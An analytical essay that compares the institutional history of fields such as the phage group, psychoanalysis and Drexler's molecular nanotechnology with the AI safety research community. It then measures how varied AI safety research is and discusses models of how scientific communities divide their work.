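The phage course most resembles ARENA, but many phage students already had a laboratory to go back to. A newcomer who finishes MATS usually has to find a job, so employers have more influence on what that person does next.

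Interpretability research has a test object much like the phage T2. Redwood's study of one sentence in GPT-2 gave other researchers a standard case on which to try their methods, as T2 did. Models also have an advantage over viruses, which mutate, because every laboratory can download an identical copy. The results are less certain to carry over to other systems. Genes work in much the same way in a phage as in its host, and phage researchers went on to apply their approach to worms, flies and zebrafish. But GPT-2 is tiny compared with today's frontier models, and the circuit Redwood found in it may be a poor guide to them. The rest of AI safety research has no shared test object, and METR and Apollo test new models as companies release them.

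METR's chart of time horizons is closer to Burns and Mitchell's work, because METR measures a regular trend without a theory of what produces it. Koopmans's warning applies to anyone who extends the trend far into the future, since it could break if companies change how they train their models. The history of the dispute suggests that this risk isn't a good reason to stop measuring.

Researchers in both older fields communicated informally, but they also published in journals that other scientists read. Hershey and Chase's paper appeared in the *Journal of General Physiology*, and *Econometrica* was open to economists with no connection to Colorado Springs. For years, by contrast, much AI safety research appeared only on the field's own forums.

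In all three cases, funding came mainly from a few sources. The Rockefeller Foundation required Delbrück to spend half his time on biology, which was more direct than the conditions on most general grants to AI safety organizations. Alfred Cowles backed a particular way of doing economics and paid a large share of the Cowles Commission's costs every year. Universities eventually paid most researchers in molecular genetics and econometrics, so neither field stayed dependent on its first donor.

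The five differ most in how they entered universities. The phage group hardly needed to move into them, while the Cowles Commission did so gradually, accepting first rooms, then university oversight, and finally a permanent home at Yale. As mathematical methods spread throughout economics, the Cowles Foundation became less distinct from the rest of the profession. AI safety has a few university centres, and many professors now accept its grants, but most of its best-known small organizations have stayed independent.

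### No rich industry to join

Neither of the older fields had a wealthy industry that hired researchers from the start. Genentech, the best-known early company to use molecular genetics, was founded in 1976, more than 30 years after Luria and Delbrück's experiment. Firms that sold forecasts from econometric models became important only in the 1960s and 1970s. Economists could work for the government, but most young researchers in both fields had to find a place at a university or research institute. Universities therefore had little competition for researchers when they took these fields over.

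A talented newcomer to AI safety can go straight to a frontier company, which has far more computing power than a university and may pay much more. Some researchers who might have become professors and trained the next generation will probably train it inside companies instead.

The companies also own what many safety researchers want to study. Any competent laboratory could grow T2 phages, and Koopmans could work with economic statistics that anyone could look up. Outsiders, including professors, can't examine the internals of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models without permission.

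## Psychoanalysis and molecular nanotechnology, which stayed apart

Psychoanalysts once held some of the most powerful jobs in American psychiatry, but universities never took over the training of new analysts. Molecular nanotechnology was a plan to build things atom by atom. Universities and governments adopted the word "nanotechnology" but showed little interest in the people who had made it famous.

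### The Berlin institute

Psychoanalysis is a theory of the unconscious mind and a treatment in which patients say whatever comes to mind, often several times a week for years. The first analysts needed little formal training. Sigmund Freud analysed his follower Max Eitingon on evening walks through Vienna. Eitingon later organized and funded the first psychoanalytic institute, which opened in Berlin on 14 February 1920. It had lecture rooms, a library and a clinic for people who could not afford an analyst, according to the encyclopedia entry *Berliner Psychoanalytisches Institut*.

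Its training had three parts:

1. The candidate became the patient of an experienced analyst (the training analysis).
2. The candidate attended seminars on theory and on cases.
3. The candidate treated patients under supervision.

Tardits writes in *The Berlin Model* that Eitingon conceded this was an organization "on the Prussian model". In 1925 Eitingon and Ernest Jones set up a committee to write international training guidelines, according to the British Psychoanalytical Society's *Ernest Jones plays central role*. The three-part training is still known as the Eitingon model. The DPG's *Bericht zur Tagung „100 Years of Psychoanalytic Training (1920-2020)“* (2020), a German report on a centenary conference, describes the model as a lasting reference for training.

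The training analysis gave a few senior people great power. At a typical American institute of the 1950s, only a *training analyst* could analyse a candidate. Existing training analysts decided who could join them, and many also told the institute whether their own patients were ready to advance. Candidates had few alternatives, because in 1938 the American Psychoanalytic Association had demanded exclusive rights over training in the United States, as Kernberg (1994) recalls. Candidates also found it hard to argue with a training analyst, who could treat an objection to the theory as a symptom.

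Such a system can reduce variety. Suppose an institute has ten training analysts, six from one school of thought and four from another, and a majority vote decides each new appointment. If they all vote for their own side, the larger school wins every vacancy, and the smaller one disappears when its four members retire. If each training analyst chose one successor instead, the split would stay at six to four.

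### Did the institutes breed conformity?

Douglas Kirsner, who studied four American psychoanalytic institutes for his book *Unfree Associations* (2000), argued that senior analysts "anointed" their successors because the field had no agreed way to measure competence. In his view, the training analysis was short and flexible at first and only later became "a means of control instead of liberation".

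Otto Kernberg, a psychiatry professor and one of the best-known analysts of his generation, made a similar complaint. In the satirical *Thirty Methods To Destroy The Creativity Of Psychoanalytic Candidates* (Kernberg, 1996), he accused institutes of being rigid and demanding allegiance. Das Unbehagen's *The Suicide of Psychoanalytic Institutes* (2012), a notice for one of his talks, summarizes his view that institutes are part guild and part religious cult, with training analysts as a "privileged priesthood". Fayek (2017), discussing a later Kernberg paper, describes his proposal to separate supervision from the power to certify candidates. Kernberg also did not expect institutes without academic support to survive long.

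These are mostly the judgements of people who knew the institutes well, and neither man compared them with medical schools, where senior staff are also powerful. Psychoanalysis as a whole was not uniform, since the followers of Melanie Klein, Heinz Kohut and Jacques Lacan disagreed widely. But dissenters often had to leave their institutes to develop their ideas. Karen Horney, who had helped to build the Berlin institute, lost her position as a training analyst in New York in 1941 and started her own institute. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that individual institutes tended to become uniform while the profession split into rival groups.

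### Chairs in psychiatry, but no outside tests

Analysts did gain a place in universities. Kernberg writes that they took psychiatry departments "by storm" in the 1940s. By the 1950s they held many of the major American chairs, according to *Psychoanalysis and Psychiatry in America* in Psychiatric News. Psychiatric Times makes the stronger claim that all the major departments, including Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, appointed analysts to lead them. It also reports that at the peak, around 1960, more than half of psychiatrists had analytic training or leanings.

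Most institutes nevertheless stayed independent of medical schools and psychology departments. An analyst could run a university department by day and teach at a private institute in the evening, and the university had no say in what the institute taught. Kernberg thinks this separation created an "ivory-tower" culture. Institutes looked down on shorter and simpler treatments based on psychoanalysis, so university researchers did most of the development.

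The institutes also had no good way to find out whether they were wrong. Their main evidence was the case report, in which an analyst described a confidential treatment that no one else had observed. The Berlin institute did better than most by publishing its results. In Otto Fenichel's report on its first ten years, 363 patients had completed an analysis, of whom 111 were "cured" and 89 "very much improved". That is a success rate of

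200 / 363 ≈ 55%

But another 241 patients had broken off treatment. If they count as failures, the rate falls to

200 / 604 ≈ 33%

Neither figure shows whether the treatment worked, because the analysts judged their own patients and had no untreated group for comparison. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck pooled results from Berlin and elsewhere and argued that psychoanalysis did no better than ordinary medical care. His comparison was also poor, because nobody had assigned the patients at random. His improvement rate for psychoanalysis also rose from 44% to 66% if he left out patients who had quit. Institutes could have answered him with better trials, but few wanted to run them.

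Psychiatry then moved away from psychoanalysis. One main purpose of the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists adopted in 1980 was to remove psychoanalytic theories about the causes of illness, as Takiue (2025) explains in *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*. *Is the Influence of Freud Declining in Psychology and Psychiatry?* attributes the decline to weak empirical support. It cites a survey of American undergraduate courses with psychoanalytic content, which found that humanities departments taught 60% and psychology departments 14%. So universities first accepted psychoanalysis and later lost interest, and its separate institutes made that interest harder to regain.

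### Drexler's assemblers

Eric Drexler, an engineer who studied at MIT, published a technical paper on molecular engineering in 1981 and a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. He proposed *assemblers*, programmable machines about the size of large molecules that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions, so that these would bond only where the designer wanted.

An assembler could also build more assemblers. In the book's example, a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, long enough for 36 doublings, and

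2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

Drexler hoped that molecular nanotechnology would make almost any product cheap. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves in the wild might consume the living world, a danger that became famous as "gray goo".

In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, to prepare for the technology. It held its first research conference in 1989, and in 1993 it began awarding prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who had suggested in 1959 that people might one day arrange atoms individually. David Baker and Fraser Stoddart, university scientists who later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, each received one. Foresight also offered $250,000 to anyone who built a tiny robotic arm and a tiny computing device to certain specifications, but no one claimed it for more than 25 years. The prizes rewarded good university chemistry,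 but they did not get anyone to build what Drexler had described.

The historian Patrick McCray calls Drexler a "visioneer" in *The Visioneers* (2012), his word for people who work out a technological future in engineering detail and campaign for it. As a student, Drexler had worked with another visioneer, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies. McCray credits Drexler with a significant part in making nanotechnology exciting. But much of the laboratory research had other origins, such as the microscope IBM scientists invented in 1981, which can image single atoms and move them.

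### How the name changed hands

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme of federal research funding, in January 2000, and President Bush signed a law establishing it in December 2003. The initiative's annual budget grew from about $460 million in 2001 to about $1.2 billion in 2005.

The initiative defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Drexler had used the word to mean manufacturing in which machines place molecules precisely. Under the new definition, a chemist who made very small particles for sunscreen was doing nanotechnology, and a researcher who designed an assembler had to compete with thousands of such chemists for money. Because the word came with grants, many researchers had good reason to adopt it.

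Scientists who wanted public money for new materials also had a reason to keep away from Drexler. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-copying machines could destroy life on Earth, a scenario known as gray goo. The scientists would not have wanted voters to associate their work with it.

### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading supporter of the federal initiative and Drexler's most prominent critic. He published his criticism in *Scientific American* in 2001, and the two exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

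Smalley's first objection was that the fingers an assembler would need could not work. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms near the bond, perhaps a dozen of them, and the machine would have to control each one. But its fingers would be made of atoms too, so there would be no room for enough of them ("fat fingers"). Many atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of going where they should ("sticky fingers").

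Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. A stiff arm would hold a whole reactive molecule at its tip and bring it to the right spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. He cited ribosomes, the molecular machines in every cell that build proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that programmable machines can assemble molecules without controlling every atom.

In his 1992 textbook, *Nanosystems*, Drexler had also dealt with the worry that heat would shake the arm too much. The typical error in its position is

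*σ* = √(*kT* / *s*)

where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the error is

√(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ / 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres

or 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would usually be accurate enough.

Smalley then made his best argument. If assemblers work like ribosomes and enzymes, he said, they probably need water, and then they can make only the kinds of things that living cells make, not steel or silicon chips. If they work without water, someone has to specify which chemical reactions they will use, because putting two molecules in the right place does not guarantee that they react in the desired way. Drexler could answer that machines outside water would bring different molecules together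 by mechanical force, and that he had analysed some of the reactions, but he had no working example.

Smalley had shown that Drexler's proposal was incomplete, but not that it was impossible. His objection about fingers misread the proposal, as Drexler showed, but Drexler's calculations could not replace an experiment. A National Research Council committee reached much the same position in 2006, finding that no one could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing. It wanted experiments that would connect the theory to physical results. By then most of the federal money was going to other work.

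### What Open Philanthropy learned from other fields

Open Philanthropy asked how donors had helped earlier fields grow. Muehlhauser (2017) chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* mainly for their resemblance to AI risk research in 2016 and the quality of the available sources. He had run MIRI until 2015, so he knew that field firsthand.

| Field | Muehlhauser's main impression |
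|---|---|
| Bioethics | Philosophers and theologians took over questions that doctors had neglected, with about $10–20 million from funders |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | Advocates sought publicity early and antagonized neighbouring scientists |
| Neoliberalism | Donors supported academics for decades, and the ideas suited wealthy people |
| Conservative legal movement | Funders criticized their own strategy and changed it |
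| American geriatrics | One foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million |
| Environmentalism and animal advocacy | Many small donors mattered more than a few large ones |

Muehlhauser concluded that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, courses, conferences and professorships, "often work". For example, by 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended short seminars in economics or law organized by Henry Manne. But he found many of his candidates in collections of philanthropic successes, so the study can't show how often the same methods fail. Bioethics was the only field he studied fairly thoroughly, and he warned that his impressions of the others were more likely to be wrong.

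He suspected that publicity for molecular nanotechnology had come before enough technical work, that its advocates had been dismissive of chemists, and that chemists had then kept them out. He was very uncertain whether any of this mattered, since doubts about feasibility might explain the field's slow growth on their own. The order of events is also less simple than he suggests, because Drexler's technical paper appeared five years before his popular book.

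MIRI also sought publicity before it did much technical work, and academics kept their distance, as Muehlhauser's account would predict. But AI safety grew quickly once researchers had capable language models to study, so the early publicity had not done lasting damage.

### Did the study change any grants?

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, took the warning seriously. In the interview *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he called nanotechnology "a great example of the mistake we really don't wanna make" in AI alignment. He said he was glad to know how publicity without strong scientific connections could make a subject taboo, but he did not name a grant that the study had changed.

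Open Philanthropy also included the study in a list of its most useful lessons about philanthropy. But *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy's review of its AI policy grants, does not mention the study. The review draws inspiration from a different success, in which two foundations paid for research that led the United States to help secure Soviet nuclear weapons.

Open Philanthropy's grants fit the study's advice, since they paid for university research, fellowships and courses. But Open Philanthropy was already supporting Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley before Muehlhauser published the study, so the study probably made it more confident in a strategy it already had.

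### The same five points

| | Psychoanalysis | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Training course | Years of analysis, seminars and supervised treatment | Conferences, but no regular course |
| Shared test object | None, since every analyst had different patients | None, since no one had built an assembler |
| Informal publication | Limited, since analysts had their own journals | A newsletter and popular books |
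| Concentrated money | Eitingon in Berlin, later fees from patients and candidates | Modest sums from private donors |
| Route into universities | Chairs in psychiatry, while most training stayed outside | The name entered, with few of Drexler's allies |

None of the first four points distinguishes psychoanalysis and molecular nanotechnology from the two fields that universities absorbed. The phage group had a course and a shared test object, but the econometricians had neither. The fifth point comes closer to distinguishing them, though it partly restates the outcome.

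A better explanation may be whether outsiders could check the results. Any good laboratory could repeat Hershey and Chase's experiment, and Milton Friedman could compare an econometric model's forecasts with what happened. But no one could sit in on another analyst's sessions, and no molecular assembler existed to test. However, this difference is easy to find in hindsight, and four cases are too few to confirm the explanation.

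Outsiders can check some AI safety results more fully than others. Anyone can download GPT-2 and look for the circuit Redwood found in it, but readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic can't see much of the evidence because Anthropic removed it.

### Trainers who choose their successors

AI safety fellowships share some features with psychoanalytic institutes. At MATS, established researchers help choose the mentors, who choose the fellows and may later write their references. Averaging advisers' ratings can work like the majority vote among training analysts, because it favours research that most advisers already like.

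The differences are larger, though. A fellow works with a mentor for months rather than years, and needs no certificate to do AI safety research. Someone MATS rejects can apply to SPAR, join a company or post results online. Mentors also come from organizations that disagree with one another, and outsiders can usually read what the fellows produce.

MATS's record is the best evidence against the comparison. If the trainers had only been training people to do the same work they did, interpretability's large share of the fellowship would have kept growing, but in 2024 MATS decided to cut it. The Alignment Forum is closer to the Berlin model because new members usually need the support of existing ones, but it controls access to a website, not a profession.

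### What happened to the word "safety"

A better-funded group could also take over the field's name, as happened to Drexler. The clearest example so far is "alignment". MIRI's work on alignment had concerned the goals of smarter-than-human systems, but in January 2022 OpenAI used the word for training language models to follow instructions. Even so, safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike had helped develop that training, whereas Drexler had little place in the nanotechnology initiative.

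The British and American governments have since moved in the opposite direction, dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation. The centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and helping American companies.

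The British government replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute but kept much of the institute's work, whereas nanotechnology researchers kept their field's name and changed the work. The subjects the government dropped, such as bias, belong to the broad definition of AI safety and were never central to the small organizations. The American name change is more worrying for those organizations, because a body with "innovation" in its title has less reason to study whether people might lose control of AI. The British change could still matter if later ministers read "security" narrowly, but it had not done so by July 2025, when the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

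## How varied the research is, and whether that matters

Many AI safety researchers read the same forums and apply to the same large donor, and some critics say that a few ideas dominate the field as a result. Checking this claim requires a way to measure variety. Whether more variety would help is a separate question, which philosophers of science have studied with mathematical models.

### Number, evenness and difference

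Ecologists, economists and energy planners all try to measure diversity. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, argued that they are all interested in some mixture of the same three properties. For a field of research, these are:

- the number of topics, which Stirling calls *variety*
- how evenly the work is spread among them, or *balance*
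- how much the topics differ from one another, or *disparity*

Any one of these can mislead on its own. A habitat with twenty species of beetle is less diverse than one with somewhat fewer species that include insects, reptiles and mammals. A country that has three very different sources of electricity but gets 90% of its supply from one of them may have a less diverse supply than a country that draws equally on three similar sources.

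Stirling proposed an index that combines all three. In its simplest form, it is the average difference between two items picked at random. Suppose that two species of beetle differ by 0.1 on some scale, and that an insect, a reptile and a mammal differ from one another by 0.9. With twenty equally common beetles, two random animals belong to different species 95% of the time, so the index is

0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095

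With one insect, one reptile and one mammal species, all equally common, it is

⅔ × 0.9 = 0.6

The second habitat scores about six times as high with far fewer species.

Biologists can use genes to measure how different species are, but there is no agreed way to measure how different, say, a theorem about idealized agents is from a test for deception. Most attempts to measure variety in research therefore cover only the number of topics and how evenly the work is spread across them.

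### The effective number of topics

The *effective number of topics* combines those two properties. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the topics' shares of the work, then

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

The sum in brackets is the chance that two pieces of work picked at random are on the same topic. American regulators use the same sum to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. If four topics each have 25% of the work, the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

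The 2025 Shallow Review, a survey of technical AI safety research, sorts papers and blog posts by topic. It has 14 topics in interpretability, with 202 outputs. The largest are sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, with 44 outputs, and reverse engineering, with 33. The other twelve have between 3 and 19 each. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by 202² gives

202² / (44² + 33² + 19² + 15² + 14² + 13² + 12² + 11² + 11² + 9² + 9² + 6² + 3² + 3²) = 40,804 / 4,578 ≈ 8.9

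The 14 topics are therefore about as varied as nine topics of equal size. By this measure, no single topic dominates interpretability, although the two largest together make up 38% of the outputs.

The same survey covers the rest of the field. The table leaves out its separate lists for individual companies.

| Area | Topics | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling and shaping models without looking inside them | 25 | 222 |
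| Interpretability | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 |
| Systems of several agents, and whose values to follow | 6 | 62 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 74 | 772 |

The effective number is about 42 for the 74 topics but only 4.5 for the seven areas, so how varied the field appears depends on which figure is quoted. The three largest areas contain 79% of the outputs, and most of that work studies or modifies the kinds of models companies already build. Agent foundations, once MIRI's main subject, has 10 outputs.

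### How far to trust the count

The reviewers drew up the categories themselves. In their *Methodology* notes, they explain that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can unite a topic. They tried having an AI system group the papers, but the results weren't very good. They also allowed the same work to appear under several topics.

These choices make a large difference to the effective number. Sparse coding and reverse engineering both try to break a model down into parts that people can understand, so another reviewer might have counted them as one topic. That topic would have 77 outputs, and the effective number for interpretability would drop from 8.9 to 5.5.

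The categories also change from year to year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) gave some single groups, such as Simplex and EleutherAI, their own entries under interpretability. It divided the field mainly into understanding models and controlling them, whereas the 2025 edition sorts work by whether researchers look inside the model. The 2024 reviewers remarked that much of the most interesting work was under "miscellaneous", which suggested that their categories were wrong. A change in the effective number between the two years would mostly reflect the reorganization.

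The number of outputs on a topic is also a poor guide to how many people work on it. The 2025 survey lists 18 outputs, about 2% of the total, on adjusting models through ordinary training so that they behave as intended. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people do this work, most of them at the companies that build the models. Counting staff instead of outputs would make the field look much more concentrated on this activity.

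The reviewers searched for papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and added all papers by about 120 safety researchers and every post on the Alignment Forum. They kept roughly a quarter of the more than 3,000 links they collected. They left out policy and misuse, and they admit that they mostly captured problems on which someone can already write a paper. Like the headcounts of the field, the survey could easily miss professors who use other terms. It also contained plain mistakes. For example, one company found three of its outputs listed under titles it had never used, apparently because a language model had invented the titles.

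Even a perfect list of topics would not show how different they are. Sparse coding, activation engineering (changing a model's internal activity to steer it) and the monitoring of concepts inside a model are listed separately, and together they account for 70 outputs, over a third of interpretability. All three rely heavily on the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activity, so they could all fail if this is not true of future models.

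### More organizations in familiar subjects

At least six of the 24 organizations founded in 2024, including Goodfire, Transluce and Guide Labs, went into interpretability, which already had more researchers than most subjects. A new group in an old subject can usefully check other groups' results, but it doesn't add a topic. Counting new organizations, as people sometimes do to show that the field is becoming more varied, can therefore overstate the change. A few recent organizations have taken up less common subjects. Softmax studies how several AI systems can come to cooperate, and LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio in 2025, wants to build an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

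One kind of work dominated the early field and another dominates it now, so the field did not go from varied to narrow, and many more people now work outside the dominant kind. In the dataset of the field's history that records those 24 foundings, philosophical and strategic work and the theory of agents together account for 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to 2026. Technical research on models rose to about 60%. The early figure rests on only nine events, but it fits what is known about MIRI and FHI.

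### The gap between safety and ethics

Researchers who study bias, privacy and other present harms usually call their subject AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they work with safety researchers:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025.
2. They kept the papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. This left 6,442.
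3. They classified each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords, and each author according to his or her papers.
4. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. There were 4,564 authors in this network.

Within the network, 83.1% of links joined authors from the same side. If these authors had chosen their partners without regard to subject, roughly half the links would have done so.

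The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the gap, though. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had written on both subjects or published mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with people on their own side. These percentages match the 83.1% exactly if every link counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. The mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the two sides, therefore seem to have been either left out of the calculation or assigned to one side.

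Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. But when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration occurs because a few people write papers with a great many others, which happens in other fields too. Roytburg and Miller call the connections between the two sides exceptionally fragile because they collapse when the best-connected authors are removed, but the connections in the shuffled networks collapse almost as fast.

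Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. This clear but not enormous difference is a better sign of a real divide. The study excludes preprints and forum posts, so it covers universities and companies better than small independent organizations, whose separation from ethics research could be greater.

### Who is missing

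Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with papers from about 35 organizations and some individual researchers. Tsinghua University is the only Chinese institution on their list, and none is based in India, Africa or Latin America. They chose the organizations from earlier surveys, so any group missing from those surveys is probably missing from the list too. The list is better evidence of who counts as an AI safety researcher in English-language surveys than of who does the research.

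Some disciplines are also scarce in AI safety research. AI ethics draws on applied philosophy, critical theory and the social study of science, and researchers from those subjects mostly attend AI ethics conferences. AI safety fellowships mainly recruit people who can run machine learning experiments, with a few exceptions such as PIBBSS.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers concentrate on injustice and on harm AI already does, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from each side. Critics of AI safety say that it takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, to prevent disasters that may never happen. Critics of AI ethics say that a demand for justice doesn't tell an engineer what to change in a model.

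Yet both groups worry about opaque models, results that others can't reproduce and weak regulation. When they work on the same problem without drawing on the same literature, they are likely to solve it twice, as happened when the mechanistic interpretability community rediscovered methods from university language research. Some tools would serve both groups, because a method that can find bias inside a model might also find deception.

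Recruiting from more countries or disciplines would not necessarily bring in different ideas, because newcomers who take the same course and work under the same mentors may end up agreeing with them. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of research on how groups learn, Zollman (2025) warns that the relationship between diversity of background and diversity of opinion is complicated.

### When it pays to divide the work

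In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays offer any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only guessing would have worked, so they never find the answer. Kitcher used the story to show that a community can do badly even when each member makes a sensible choice.

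An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off clearer. Ten researchers can use method A, which has an 80% chance of being workable at all, or method B, which has a 50% chance. Whether one is workable has no bearing on the other. If a method is workable, each researcher who uses it has a 30% chance of making it succeed. With *n* researchers, the chances of success are

method A: 0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

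method B: 0.5 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

If all ten use A, they succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.972 ≈ 0.78. If seven use A and three use B, the chances are about 0.734 for A and 0.329 for B, so the chance that at least one method succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.734) × (1 − 0.329) ≈ 0.82

This split is the best possible. The tenth person on A adds only about one percentage point, because nine others are already trying the same thing, whereas the first person on B gives it a 15% chance of working. But the community gains just four points by dividing the work, and with four researchers or fewer it would do better to put everyone on A.

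Kitcher simplified his own calculation by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, but he similarly concluded that dividing the work helps when there are many researchers, each of them makes a real difference, and the second method isn't much worse than the first.

He also thought that selfish researchers might divide themselves up better than high-minded ones. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all ten on A, each has a chance of about 7.8%. Someone who switches to B alone has a 15% chance, so somebody will switch. Once seven people are on A and three on B, each has a chance of about 11%, and nobody gains by moving. (This ignores the question of who gets the prize if both methods work.)

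In AI safety, ambition may have the opposite effect. A newcomer who needs a reference or a grant often does better by choosing a subject that established researchers already value than by being the only person to try something else. Zollman describes a related problem: individuals tend to explore too little, because testing an unpromising idea sets back the person who does it while everyone else learns from the result. Donors can correct this by paying for exploration, but if one donor dominates, it has to be willing to fund ideas its own staff think are unlikely to work.

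Some arguments for dividing scientific work have turned out to be faulty. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) re-examined a well-known 2009 model and found errors in the argument based on it. They also argued that deliberately seeking new approaches isn't always the best search strategy. Their criticism doesn't affect Kitcher's calculation, but it is a reason not to assume that novelty is valuable in itself.

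### Settling on an answer too early

In 2007 Kevin Zollman used a computer model to study what happens when researchers share their results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with the example of doctors who have an old drug and a new one. They know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The model then runs in rounds:

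1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who are more than 50% confident give the new drug to a fixed number of patients. The others use the old one.
3. Each doctor sees his or her own results and those of the colleagues he or she is in touch with.
4. They all revise their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and begin again.

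Suppose a doctor is 51% confident and tries the new drug on 1,000 patients. By bad luck only 490 recover, 20 fewer than the number who don't. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by

(0.499 / 0.501)²⁰ ≈ 0.92

The doctor's confidence falls to 49% and the doctor goes back to the old drug. Results at least this bad happen about a quarter of the time even though the new drug is better.

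If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky trial can discourage every doctor who was unsure about the new drug. Once nobody uses it, the doctors learn nothing more about it and can't correct the mistake. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, the bad news spreads more slowly, and someone is more likely to keep testing the drug long enough to discover that it works. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were right more often.

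Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with groups of 4 to 100 researchers and success rates of up to 70% for the better option, running each combination at least 10,000 times. Isolation helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time and the two options were almost equally good. If researchers are trying to tell whether the new drug works 60% or 40% of the time, for instance, a trial with 1,000 patients will practically never mislead them. Isolated groups are then no more accurate, and they learn more slowly. In a later survey, Zollman accepts that variety matters for hard problems and not for easy ones. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups found better solutions when their members could see less of one another's work.

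Zollman suggested research on stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954 an influential study convinced many doctors that bacteria can't live in the stomach, and the bacterial explanation of ulcers regained support only in the 1980s. But a later analysis of the medical literature disputes that the study's wide circulation caused the delay, and suggests that other examples may be hard to find. The model describes something that could happen in science, but there is little evidence so far of how often it does.

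AI safety has both kinds of problem. Researchers can find out fairly quickly whether one detector of deception beats another on a given test, so they have good reason to share those results at once. It is much harder to tell which broad approach will work on systems far more capable than today's, because nobody has such a system to test. Few people work on each approach and the evidence is weak, which is closer to the conditions in which early agreement is dangerous. Even so, secrecy like MIRI's is a poor remedy, because in Zollman's model isolated researchers still pass their results to someone, and a good idea eventually reaches the whole group.

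### Replication in centralized communities

Some evidence from real research suggests that tightly knit communities make more mistakes. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) took 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles about how particular drugs or chemicals affect particular genes, and compared them with data from a large programme that had measured many such effects in a uniform way. Claims from centralized communities, in which the same authors contribute to many papers and use similar methods, held up less often than claims from more independent teams with more varied methods.

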